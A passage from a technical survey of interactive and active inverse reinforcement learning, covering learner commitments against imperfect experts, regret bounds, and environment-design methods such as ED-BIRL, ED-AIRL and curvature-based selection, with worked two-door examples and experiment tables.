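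If the expert gives that response, it rules out the guess and every other reward that would have made exactly the same responses optimal. For each of the learner's deterministic commitments, the proof groups all possible rewards by the responses they make optimal. There are finitely many commitments and finitely many groups for each. Every bad commitment has some chance of drawing a response that eliminates a whole group, and random tie-breaking keeps this chance from shrinking to zero. The learner therefore eventually runs out of guesses that lead to bad commitments. Many rewards may still be feasible at that point, but they all lead to optimal cooperation.

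The proof gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. The learner in the maze has six actions in each of 392 states, so it has about $10^{305}$ deterministic commitments, and the proof allows for mistakes with every suboptimal one.

### A wrong guess that nothing contradicts

The two-door example doesn't satisfy the condition in Proposition 1. Suppose the learner guesses that only room B is rewarding, as in the last row of the table. Under this guess every $p$ is equally good, because the expert can always take the left door. If the learner picks $p = 0$, the right door leads to the worthless room C, so the expert goes left, as the learner expected. This shows only that B is worth at least as much as C, so the guess remains feasible. A learner that keeps the guess and the commitment will lose 0.3 in every episode.

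The random vector $c$ helps the learner escape. Sooner or later it picks a different corner, tries $p = 1$ and sees the expert go right, which rules out the guess that only B is rewarding. But this doesn't solve the problem completely. After a trip to the left at $p = 0.5$ and one to the right at $p = 1$, the feasible set has three corners, with these rewards for rooms A, B and C:

- $(2/3, 1/3, 0)$, which leads to $p = 1$
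- $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$, under which every $p$ is equally good
- $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$, the constant reward, which the learner discards

If all directions of $c$ are equally likely, the learner picks the second corner in three out of seven episodes. If its planner then breaks the tie in favour of $p = 0$, the expert goes left and the learner learns nothing new. Its regret then averages about 0.13 per episode, however long it continues. Kleine Büning and colleagues note that their proof doesn't require a random $c$ and that they used one because it improved exploration in their experiments. When the condition fails, a random $c$ can reduce the loss but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it.

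The learner could have avoided this loss by setting $p = 1$. Once it knows that B is worth at least as much as C, this can't do worse than setting $p = 0$, because the expert can still go left if room A turns out to be worthless. So the learner should break ties in favour of commitments that might turn out better than it expects. Averaging the feasible rewards wouldn't achieve this, because after the first trip to the left the average estimate gives A and C the same value, and the learner again has no reason to choose one $p$ over another.

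Correcting the learner's mistakes would also help. In the repeated tasks of Amin and colleagues, the person shows the agent what it should have done whenever it makes a serious mistake. In interactive inverse reinforcement learning, the expert shows only the best response to the learner's commitment. If the commitment is bad, a skilled response partly makes up for it and may leave the learner with no sign of the mistake.

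*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the curse of expertise. It studies a leader and a follower who share a reward that only the follower knows. Unlike the learner here, the leader also sees a noisy measurement of the reward after each round, but it still may be unable to learn efficiently.

In their example, the leader chooses a direction $a$ and the best direction $\theta$ is unknown. The follower can either go along with the leader's choice, which is worth $\theta \cdot a$, or switch to a fallback worth $1 - \Delta$. The resulting reward is

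$$\max\{1 - \Delta,\; \theta \cdot a\}.$$

With $\Delta = 0.3$ the fallback is worth 0.7, the same as room B. Unless the leader chooses a direction close to $\theta$, the follower uses the fallback, and the leader sees the same response and the same average reward as for any other poor choice. The two-door learner can escape by trying the opposite extreme of its only setting, but a learner with many independent choices may have to search for a very long time. In $d$ dimensions, the number of rounds needed to reduce the average regret to $\varepsilon$ grows at least in proportion to $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-2)/2}$. With $d = 22$, halving $\varepsilon$ makes this lower bound about a thousand times larger.

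Seeing the follower's responses can also make learning much faster. Zhao and colleagues show that if the follower's best action directly reveals $\theta$, apart from some noise, the leader's total regret grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the leader couldn't see the responses, its regret would grow with the square root of the number of rounds.

They also give an example where the leader has to accept a guaranteed loss in order to learn. One action earns only half of the best possible reward, but the follower's response to it reveals exactly which action is best. An optimistic leader never tries it, because it takes only actions that might turn out to be the best. The algorithm of Kleine Büning and colleagues wouldn't take such an action in order to learn either, because it always takes the action that is best under its current estimate and explores only as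 a side effect of errors in that estimate.

### Planning around an expert's mistakes

Lemma 2 fails when the expert makes mistakes. The expert might not reliably follow its half of the best joint policy, so the learner may do better with a commitment that makes mistakes rarer or less harmful.

Ordinary planning methods find the best action in each state by working backwards from later states. This requires one policy to be at least as good as every other from every starting state, which Kleine Büning and colleagues call a dominating policy. Their Theorem 3 shows that there may be no dominating policy for the learner to commit to when the expert is Boltzmann-rational, or when the expert's choice probabilities are proportional to any other strictly increasing function of the Q-values.

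In the paper's counterexample, the expert first chooses between a good state and a side room. In the side room, only the learner's action matters, and it leads either to a small reward or to nothing. Suppose the good state is worth 1, the small reward is 0.7, the expert has $\beta = 5$, and there is no discounting.

| Where the learner's action in the side room leads | Chance that the expert enters the side room | Expected reward from the start | Expected reward from the side room |
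|---|---|---|---|
| to the reward of 0.7 | 18% | 0.945 | 0.7 |
| to nothing | 0.7% | 0.993 | 0 |

If the episode starts in the side room, the learner should provide the small reward. If it starts one step earlier, the learner should commit to providing nothing, because the side room is then so unattractive that the expert almost never enters it by mistake. No single commitment is best from both states, so the definition of regret has to specify how likely each starting state is.

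Lemma 3 extends the result to an $\varepsilon$-greedy expert, which takes the best action with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and otherwise picks one at random. The counterexample relies on an expert that plans as though it will make no mistakes later. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and two actions, the expert chooses the wrong one 10% of the time. It can go to a safe state worth 1 or to a risky state, where the right action earns 2 and the wrong one loses 17. The risky state is worth only $0.9 \cdot 2 - 0.1 \cdot 17 = 0.1$ on average, but the expert aims for it because it expects to earn 2 there. The expected reward from the start is therefore 0.19. If the learner commits to an action that makes the risky state worth 0 whatever the expert does there, the expert aims for the safe state instead, and the expected reward rises to 0.9. For an episode that begins in the risky state, however, this commitment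 lowers the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.

In general Stackelberg games, *Responding to Promises* (2024) reports that there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for finding the leader's best commitment against even one follower that responds by the Boltzmann formula. Kleine Büning and colleagues use an approximation that keeps two estimates of each state's value. One is the expert's own estimate, which assumes that the expert will act optimally from the next step on. The other is the learner's, which allows for the expert's mistakes. In each state, the learner does the following:

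1. For each of its own actions, it uses the expert's estimate to calculate how likely the expert is to choose each response.
2. It picks the action with the highest expected value by its own estimate, given those probabilities.
3. It updates both estimates, using the expert's actual choice probabilities for its own and the expert's best action for the expert's.

It goes through all the states repeatedly until its own estimate settles. The version for $\varepsilon$-greedy experts works in much the same way.

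The approximation assumes that a dominating commitment exists, so it can be suboptimal in the cases the counterexamples describe. In the side-room example, a learner using it would provide the small reward and get 0.945 instead of 0.993, a minor loss. In the $\varepsilon$-greedy example, the learner would leave the risky state open and get 0.19 instead of 0.9.

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested both versions, with the reward known, against a learner that committed to its half of the best joint policy. The approximations did better in both test environments, with the largest advantage for unreliable experts and almost none at $\beta = 20$. Allowing for the expert's mistakes therefore helps, but the tests don't show how close the approximations came to the best possible commitment.

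When the reward is unknown, the learner applies this planner to the averages from its Bayesian inference. This method is also greedy, and Proposition 1 doesn't cover it. The learner can still fall into the trap in the two-door example when the expert makes mistakes, because at $p = 0$ even the wrong door leads only to room C.

Suppose the learner knows that $\beta = 5$, considers all rewards between 0 and 1 equally likely, and has watched the expert at $p = 0$ for a long time. It knows that B is worth 0.7 more than C but knows nothing about A, so its average estimates are 0.5 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.15 for C. Under these estimates the best commitment is still $p = 0$, with an expected reward of about 0.83 compared with 0.80 at $p = 1$. As in the side-room example, the learner believes that both rooms behind the right door are worse than B, so it prefers to put the worse one there to keep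 the expert from choosing that door by mistake. Under the true rewards, staying at $p = 0$ loses about 0.27 reward per episode.

### Maze-Maker and random problems

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested their algorithms in two simulated environments. Maze-Maker, the maze mentioned earlier, is a 7-by-7 grid. At each step, the learner unlocks two of the four doors around a cart, and the expert moves the cart. A permitted move succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the cart goes to a random neighbouring square. The grid contains rewards of 1, 2 and 3, which disappear once the cart reaches them. A state consists of the cart's position and the remaining rewards, so there are $49 \times 8 = 392$ states.

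The other environment consisted of problems with 200 states, four actions for each agent, and randomly drawn dynamics and rewards. Each agent's influence on the transitions was limited. The discount factor was 0.9 in both environments.

In the first set of experiments, the expert was optimal and the learner saw its whole policy. These experiments compared the paper's interactive linear-programming algorithm with Ng and Russell's method, which chooses the reward that best separates the expert's actions from the alternatives. Ng and Russell's method used only the expert's response to one randomly chosen initial commitment. After a few episodes, the interactive algorithm had much lower regret per episode, averaged over five runs, in both environments.

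The second set tested the Bayesian learner against a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 10$. The interactive learner estimated the reward better and had lower regret than a learner that received more trajectories under the same initial commitment. These results are averages over ten runs, and the regret curves in the conference slides of Kleine Büning and colleagues cover 30 episodes.

The Bayesian comparison is the more informative of the two. Both learners receive a new trajectory in each episode and use the same kind of inference, so the main difference is whether the expert's environment changes. This gives fairly direct evidence that varied commitments produce better information than repeated ones. In the experiments with an optimal expert, the two learners also used different rules for choosing among feasible rewards, which could explain part of the gap.

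Neither comparison shows that the interactive learner chooses its commitments well. Testing this would have required a learner that also saw many environments but picked them at random, and perhaps another that deliberately sought information. In Amin and Singh's grid experiments, even randomly chosen mazes removed most of the error left after one maze, and random commitments might have done the same here.

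The interactive learner had lower regret than the baseline, even though the measure favours the baseline in one respect. The interactive learner's regret is calculated from the policies it committed to while learning, whereas the baseline's is calculated from the policy it would choose after seeing the data and excludes the episodes needed to collect them.

None of these experiments had human participants. The simulated experts followed exactly the behavioural model the learner assumed, and the learner knew the dynamics, so the results show what happens when these assumptions hold.

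*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, a later paper by other researchers, also tested a version of the 2022 method. In one scenario, from the computer game StarCraft II, two agents fight an enemy together and share a reward that only one of them knows. The method reached an average total reward of 18.94, compared with 19.01 when both agents knew the reward. This is encouraging for a task with continuous states, although the expert was again a program.

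### Regret bounds since 2022

Proposition 1 establishes that the average regret eventually vanishes, but not how quickly. Kleine Büning and colleagues left open whether one could prove upper and lower bounds. Several later papers prove bounds for related problems, but each makes an important change to what the learner sees or does.

Chen, Wang and Yang (2023), in *Actions Speak What You Want*, come closest. Their leader announces a policy for a whole episode, and the follower responds according to a version of the Boltzmann model in which it plans for its own future randomness. The leader has to infer the follower's reward from the follower's actions. In each episode, it chooses the policy with the highest value under any model that fits the data reasonably well. Its total regret over $T$ episodes grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, even if the follower plans many steps ahead. A learner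 following this rule would soon try $p = 1$ in the two-door example, because room A might be excellent.

But this leader observes its own reward. If the two agents share a reward, the leader sees what the learner in interactive inverse reinforcement learning has to infer. For followers that plan ahead, the theorem also assumes that a known weighted sum of the follower's rewards over its actions is the same in every state. A reward that depends only on the state satisfies this assumption only if it is constant, so the theorem doesn't cover the rewards that Kleine Büning and colleagues study. The bound also contains a term that grows only logarithmically with $T$ but exponentially with the follower's reliability, and this term could dominate for a long time.

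*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of play. In each round, a person sees what is currently wanted and acts first. The assistant sees that action, responds, and then sees the shared reward. The paper gives learning rules for both sides and compares their total reward with a fraction $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over $T$ rounds, the shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt{T}$ if the two sides agree in advance on how to translate sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant. Even though the assistant sees the rewards, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

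In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) study a learner, the leader, that meets a new follower in each round, drawn at random from an unknown population with unknown payoffs. They prove that a leader that sees only the followers' best responses can't ensure that its average regret goes to zero. If it also finds out each follower's type after the round, its total regret can grow as slowly as about $\sqrt{T}$. Kleine Büning and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the expert's reward never changes.

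Stronger bounds exist for online inverse linear optimization, where total regret can stay finite however many rounds there are. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) gives a bound proportional to $d \log d$ for certain kinds of option sets, where $d$ is the number of unknown components. But in that problem the expert corrects the learner's choice in every round, while a learner whose commitments shape the expert's environment never sees which commitment the expert would have made in its place.

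The paper with the StarCraft experiment proves a different kind of guarantee. Its learner adjusts its policy in small steps, and after $K$ steps the average squared size of the gradient is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the learner approaches a point where small changes no longer help. The guarantee doesn't limit how much reward the learner loses on the way, and a very different commitment could still be much better.

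## Which environments should a learner choose to learn the reward fastest?

If the learner doesn't have to cooperate while it learns, it loses nothing by running an episode at $p = 0.7$. It can treat every demonstration as an experiment, and only the accuracy of its final reward estimate matters. Amin and Singh studied the case where the learner can also set the dynamics directly, rather than through its own behaviour. Their learner sees the whole policy of an optimal expert and can choose its environments greedily. Newer methods work with a few trajectories from an imperfect expert.

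Choosing environments suits tasks where demonstrations are hard to obtain and the environment is easy to change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the examples of a robotics lab that varies the mass or friction of objects and a driving simulator that varies the road conditions. In both cases, each demonstration takes a skilled person's time.

### Where would the current estimate do worst?

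One answer comes from Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. (Kleine Buening is the Kleine Büning of the 2022 paper, with a different spelling.) Suppose the learner had to take the expert's place in an environment with dynamics $T$ and followed policy $\pi$. If the true reward were $R$, it would lose $V^*_{R,T} - V^\pi_{R,T}$ compared with the best policy. The learner doesn't know $R$, so it averages this loss over its current beliefs. The result is the Bayesian regret:

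$$\mathrm{BR}(T,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big].$$

In each environment, some policy makes this regret as small as possible. The learner chooses the environment where even that policy has the highest regret:

$$\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\,\mathrm{BR}(T,\pi).$$

This is the maximin Bayesian regret rule. Because values are linear in the rewards, the inner minimisation is an ordinary planning problem, and the best policy is the optimal one for the average of the rewards the learner considers possible.

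In the two-door example, suppose the learner starts with equal odds on all rewards between 0 and 1 and has seen an optimal expert go left at $p = 0.5$. Its average estimates are equal for A and C and higher for B, so on its own it would go left at every $p$. At $p = 0.5$ its regret is zero, because no reward consistent with the expert's choice makes the right door better there. At $p = 1$ the regret is about 0.02, since A might be worth more than B. The regret is highest at the two extremes of $p$, so the learner tries one of them.

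Suppose the learner picks $p = 1$ and the expert goes right. The learner now knows that A is the best room and that B's value is in the upper half of the range between C's value and A's. Its regret is highest at $p = 0.75$, where it has no idea which door is better, so it picks that next. The expert goes right again, and the next choice is $p = 0.625$. From here on, the rule reproduces the bisection that narrowed down B's value, though it wasn't designed to.

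Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the maximin regret reaches zero, the average reward leads to an optimal policy in every available environment. The learner can then stop, even if it is still unsure about some rewards.

### ED-BIRL and the three goals

ED-BIRL combines this rule with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It draws a sample of rewards from its posterior distribution, given all the demonstrations so far.
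2. For each candidate environment, it plans a policy with the average of these rewards.
3. It calculates how much this policy would lose under each sampled reward, and averages the losses.
4. It asks for a demonstration in the environment with the highest average loss, then updates the posterior.

If there are too many environments to try one by one, the learner can build an environment state by state, provided it can choose the transitions in each state independently. A modified form of value iteration then picks the transitions that widen the gap between the average reward's policy and the optimal policies.

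Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this in a maze with three goal squares worth 1 and strips of lava worth −1. The learner could move obstacles but not the goals or lava, and it saw two trajectories in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and all the lava strips. On a second layout, it again found every goal but only some of the lava.

In a single fixed maze, the expert always walked to the nearest goal, so the learner never identified the other two. ED-BIRL built mazes that forced the expert to visit a goal the learner hadn't yet identified. Blocking the way to a known goal makes the learner's current reward estimate a poor guide, so regret is high.

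Randomly generated mazes did badly in comparison, partly because some of them walled the expert in. In a fairer version, the area around the start was kept clear of obstacles and the learner saw eight mazes, but it still missed some of the goals because the shortest route kept leading to the same goal.

These maze results are illustrations, not averages over many runs. A more systematic test used only five random problems, each with 50 states and four actions. Over ten rounds, ED-BIRL did better in 500 test environments than a learner that chose environments at random and a learner that always watched the expert in the same environment. ED-BIRL also did slightly better than the second learner in the one environment that learner had watched.

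### ED-AIRL and continuous control

Sampling from a posterior is too slow for robots and other systems with continuous states, so Kleine Buening and colleagues built on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) for these systems. AIRL, a method from 2018, trains two neural networks against each other. The policy is trained to behave like the expert. The discriminator is trained to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and learns a reward function in the process.

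Their extension to several environments trains a separate policy and discriminator for each. All the discriminators share one network $g(s)$ for the reward, but each has its own shaping term $h_i$:

$$f_i(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s).$$

The shaping terms can absorb whatever is specific to one environment, which leaves $g$ to explain what the demonstrations have in common.

AIRL produces a single estimate and no posterior, so ED-AIRL needs a substitute for the learner's uncertainty:

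1. The learner watches the expert in a first environment.
2. It estimates a separate reward $R_i$ from each environment's demonstrations, and a joint reward from all of them together.
3. For each candidate environment, it plans a policy with the joint reward and calculates how much this policy would lose if each $R_i$ were the true reward.
4. It picks the environment with the largest total loss, observes the expert there, and repeats the last three steps.

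The separate estimates serve as a rough substitute for samples from a posterior. They may all be wrong in the same way, and the calculated regret would then be low where the real regret is high.

The experiments used a continuous maze and four simulated robots. The learner could choose from 20 demonstration environments, which differed in walls, body shapes or gravity, and saw 50 trajectories in total. The learned reward was then used to train new policies in ten test environments that the learner had never seen. In the scores below, 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert.

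| Task | Actively chosen (ED-AIRL) | Randomly chosen | One environment | Best imitation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 22 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 130 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | 53 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −6 |
| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 | 75 |

Active choice had a large lead over random choice in the continuous maze and Swimmer, but not in Hopper or HalfCheetah. Both leads are uncertain, at only about 1.5 and 1.2 times their standard errors. In the demonstration environments, the leads were 16 and 35 points, each nearly twice its standard error. The clearest evidence for using several environments comes from Hopper, where both methods that did so scored about 20 points more than AIRL with one environment.

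The continuous maze also shows the problem with learning from only one environment. The expert collected three targets in the order right, middle, left, and AIRL learned a reward for that order. If a wall blocked the right target, this reward would penalise an agent for collecting the other two. ED-AIRL learned a reward that didn't favour any order.

ED-AIRL needs a lot of computation because it must train new policies for every candidate environment and every past estimate. The number of policies grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five rounds took between half a day and a day on one machine.

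### Unpredictable behaviour and informative behaviour

Regret measures how much is at stake in an environment rather than how much a demonstration there would reveal. Other rules target that information directly. *AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that generates environments in which the entropy of the expert's behaviour is as high as possible. Entropy measures unpredictability, so the learner looks for environments in which the expert's behaviour is hardest to predict.

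If the expert is deterministic, this makes sense. The learner could predict such an expert perfectly if it knew the reward, so any uncertainty about the behaviour comes from uncertainty about the reward. A Boltzmann-rational expert is partly unpredictable even to someone who knows its reward. Expected information gain subtracts this part:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid R,T}\big[\log p(\tau \mid R,T) - \log p(\tau \mid T)\big].$$

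Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $p(\tau \mid R,T)$ is its probability if the reward is $R$, and $p(\tau \mid T)$ is its probability under the learner's current beliefs. The gain is large if knowing the reward would make the expert much easier to predict.

The two-door example shows how much the two measures can differ. The learner again knows $\beta = 5$ and gives equal odds to the true rewards and to the false set with the values of A and C swapped. It can choose $p = 0.5$, $p = 1$, or a hall in which both doors lead to room B.

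| Environment | Goes right under the true rewards | Goes right under the false rewards | Entropy of the choice | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 27% | 27% | 0.84 bits | 0 |
| p = 1 | 82% | 3% | 0.98 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Both doors lead to B | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |

A learner that maximised entropy would choose the hall where both doors lead to B and learn nothing, however often it watched.

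Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same failure in an experiment. Their 6-by-6 grid contained a "jail" square that the expert couldn't leave. All actions there had the same effect, so the expert picked among them at random. An earlier rule, which selected for trajectories with high action entropy, chose a demonstration from the jail every time. In a second grid, with random rewards and no jail, this rule beat random choice at first and then levelled off, probably because the expert's own randomness made up more and more of the remaining entropy.

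Bajgar and colleagues estimate the information gain by simulation. They draw rewards from the posterior, simulate an expert for each one, and compare how likely each trajectory is under the reward that produced it with its average likelihood across all the rewards. In both grids, this method gave better estimates and policies than the other rules they tried. It can also be used to choose dynamics, but in the experiments they used it only to choose the expert's starting square.

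The learner doesn't need all information about the reward. For example, a learner that already knows to avoid lava doesn't need a precise estimate of how bad lava is. In a later paper, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) propose maximising information about the mistakes in the learner's own policy.

One experiment compared the two aims in a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting squares, where much of the grid hardly mattered. The learner that sought information about its own mistakes, giving more weight to squares it was likely to visit, had no regret left after 50 queries. The learner that sought information about the reward did worse. In another grid, where every square was an equally likely start, the two learners did about equally well.

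Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations the learner needs for a reliable policy, but it is far too loose for planning. With 100 states, four actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 90% chance of losing less than 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations.

### Measuring information by curvature

Estimating the information gain by simulation requires many simulated experts for each candidate environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates a related quantity from a single reward estimate. It assumes that the learner knows $\beta$ and that the expert accounts for its own future randomness when planning. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner must infer the weights $\theta$. A feature can be as simple as whether the expert takes a certain action in a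 certain state.

Let $V^*_P(\theta)$ be the highest value that the expert can achieve under dynamics $P$, including its bonus for randomness. The slope of this function with respect to a weight equals the amount of that feature the expert collects. The curvature is therefore how quickly this amount changes as the weight changes. If a small change in a weight would noticeably alter the expert's behaviour, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate it. If the change wouldn't alter the behaviour at all, the curvature is zero, and no number of demonstrations under $P$ can help. The matrix of second derivatives,

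$$H_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V^*_P(\theta),$$

contains the curvature in every direction, which means for every way of changing several weights at once.

In the two-door example with $\beta = 5$ and $p = 0.5$, adding 0.1 to the right door's value would raise its share of trips from 27% to 38%, so the curvature in this direction is high. Adding 0.1 to room A and subtracting 0.1 from room C would leave that share unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero.

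The directions that the learner can estimate under $P$ form the identifiable subspace of $P$. This subspace excludes potential shaping and changes to the rewards of states that the expert can't reach. At $p = 0.5$ it has one dimension, the difference in value between the two doors. At $p = 1$ it also has one dimension, the difference between A and B. Together the two subspaces span all the differences between the three rooms, and no other value of $p$ could add anything.

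The method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner uses each available environment in turn (a round-robin) and then estimates the weights from all the demonstrations.
2. In the active phase, it adds up the curvature matrices of the environments it has used so far, each counted as often as it was used. It calls the sum $H_k$.
3. For each available environment, it calculates the information gain

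$$g_k(P) = \big\lVert H_k^{-1/2}\, H_P\, H_k^{-1/2} \big\rVert,$$

which is large if $P$ provides a lot of information in some direction where the earlier demonstrations provided little.

4. It watches the expert in the environment with the highest gain, updates the weights, and returns to step 2.

Suppose the two-door learner can choose from ten environments. Nine have $p = 0.5$ and differ only in the colour of the walls, and the tenth has $p = 1$. Once the learner has seen both values of $p$, the information gain of each environment is 1 divided by the number of demonstrations seen at its value of $p$. The learner therefore alternates between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 1$. After 100 demonstrations it has seen 50 at $p = 1$, whereas it would have seen only 10 if it had cycled through the ten environments in turn.

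### What the guarantee covers

The learner needs to estimate the weights well enough to plan well in any available environment. The paper proves that, after a long enough warm-up, the loss from planning with the estimate under $P$ is at most proportional to $g_k(P)$. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment with the most information left to gain, which is the one the learner chooses next.

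After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the largest loss in any available environment is at most

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}\right).$$

$d_U$ is the number of directions that the available environments can together identify, $d_\star$ is a similar number that also allows for chance in the demonstrations, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The bound requires that the warm-up takes up at most half of the rounds and that $m$ isn't too large. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For a pure round-robin, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of $d_U$.

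An environment outside the available set may depend on directions that none of the available environments can identify. The bound then has a second term, proportional to the new environment's curvature in those directions. More demonstrations don't shrink this term. Careful selection can reduce the first term faster, but reducing the second requires a different set of environments. For example, if all ten two-door environments had $p = 0.5$, the learner might still choose the wrong door at $p = 1$ after any number of demonstrations.

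The guarantee has little bearing on the paper's own experiments. Its warm-up condition depends on the trajectory length and the expert's reliability, which were 100 steps and $\beta = 20$ in the experiments. A calculation from the paper's formulas shows that meeting the condition with these values would take more than ten million rounds, but the experiments lasted 100. The authors call the condition conservative and set the warm-up to a third of the rounds.

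Active choice has a better bound than round-robin only if there are more environments than identifiable directions. The maze experiment had 100 environments and 245 unknown weights, most of which were probably identifiable, so the theory doesn't explain why active choice did better there.

### Twenty trajectories instead of a hundred

The mazes in that experiment were 7-by-7 grids, ranging from nearly empty to having every goal blocked. The expert received a reward for waiting on any of three goal squares, and the learner saw one trajectory per round. A learner that actively chose mazes from the first round needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case loss that cycling through the mazes in turn reached with 100. With the warm-up, the learner caught up after about 60.

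The other experiment used random problems with 20 states and five actions, with ten dynamics to choose from. The sets of dynamics were built to have different kinds of variety. In a uniformly diverse set, a reward learned under one of the dynamics transfers about equally badly to each of the others. In an arbitrarily diverse set, some of the dynamics overlap a lot and others are isolated. After 100 trajectories, each learned reward was used to plan under 1,000 new dynamics. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100.

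| How the learner chose | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Round-robin warm-up, then actively | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Maximin Bayesian regret (2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the active learner's loss was about a quarter lower than the 2024 method's and a third lower than the round-robin's. These differences are many times their standard errors over 20 runs. The active learner concentrated on dynamics that had a lot in common with the others and on the most isolated one, similar to how the two-door learner divides its time between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 1$.

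The version without a warm-up did best in both experiments, although the guarantee doesn't cover it. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, the loss in the available environments rose steadily with the length of the warm-up. A warm-up of a third of the rounds raised the loss by about 15%, and a round-robin throughout roughly tripled it. The paper's suggested explanation is that the active rule may not need a warm-up because it naturally starts with environments that cover new directions.

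In all these experiments, the state space was small and the simulated expert behaved exactly as the learner assumed. The 2024 method had to work with robots whose dynamics it could only simulate, so the table doesn't show which method would do better on that kind of task.

### Can an expert teach anything in a maze it cannot solve?

The two papers seem to contradict each other about mazes in which the expert can't reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that such mazes "yield no information at all" and see it as an advantage that their rule generally avoids them. In the 2026 experiment, about a third of the mazes were unsolvable, and the active learner often chose them.

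A demonstration is informative if different rewards would have led to different behaviour, regardless of whether the expert can reach a goal. An expert that is walled in at the start has no choices that matter, so it behaves the same way whatever it wants. One of the 2024 continuous mazes was deliberately built this way, with an agent that couldn't move at all. Such environments are like the jail, or the hall in which both doors lead to room B, and the 2024 claim is correct for them.

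In an open maze with only the goals blocked, by contrast, the expert would go to a reachable square if it had a reward. The expert in the 2026 experiment chose all its actions equally often, so the learner could infer that no reachable square was better than the others. This helped because the learner had to estimate a weight for each of five actions in each of 49 squares, and all but three of those weights were zero. An expert that can reach a goal soon goes there and stays, so the learner finds out much less about the rest of the maze.

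An unsolvable maze can't show where the goals are, which was the main thing the 2024 learner had to find out. Its rule still wouldn't avoid all such mazes, because the learner doesn't know in advance where the goals are and so can't tell that a maze is unsolvable. As long as it believes that some reachable square might have a reward, the maze has positive regret, and the learner may choose it. The regret approaches zero only once the learner is confident about all the reachable squares, and then it has little reason to choose the maze again.

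The inference from an open maze also depends on how the expert behaves when several actions are equally good. If it chooses evenly among them, the learner can tell that it is indifferent, but if it stands still, it could either be indifferent or like the square it is on.

### When choosing carefully makes no difference

If all the available environments reveal the same things about the reward, it doesn't matter which ones the learner picks. When the 2026 paper tested sets of equivalent dynamics, all the methods did about equally well. Imitation methods, which don't infer a reward, were still competitive.

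Variety alone doesn't make active choice worthwhile either. In the uniformly diverse sets, all the environments were about equally informative, so the active learner chose them about equally often. Its loss on new dynamics was 2.86, against 3.15 for the round-robin, and the 2024 method did slightly worse than the round-robin. Active choice is worthwhile when some environments are redundant and a few are not, as with the nine two-door environments at $p = 0.5$ and the one at $p = 1$.

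The learner may also have to choose all its environments before it sees any demonstrations, for instance if the expert is available for only one day. The 2026 paper handles this case with a version that calculates the curvature as though every weight were zero. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, the best variant of this version had a loss of 12.64, almost the same as the active learner's. In the mazes it did worse than a round-robin, so the active learner's advantage there came from reacting to what the expert had done.

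A good choice of environments can't make up for a method that fails to infer the reward. In the Ant task, all three versions of AIRL scored far below a random policy, with or without active choice, while an imitation method reached 75. In the Swimmer task, the learner didn't need to infer a reward. Copying the expert's actions from 50 trajectories in one environment scored 130 in the test environments, nearly twice ED-AIRL's score, because the same movements worked well even when the body or gravity changed.

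## What if the expert is not the one the learner assumes?

Choosing good environments only helps if the learner interprets the expert's behaviour correctly. Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that the expert knows the learner's commitment, maximises only the current episode's reward, follows a known model of behaviour, and shares the learner's reward. Real people may violate any of these assumptions. Some violations only distort the learner's estimate of the reward, while others lead it to choose a bad commitment.

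### When the expert doesn't know the commitment

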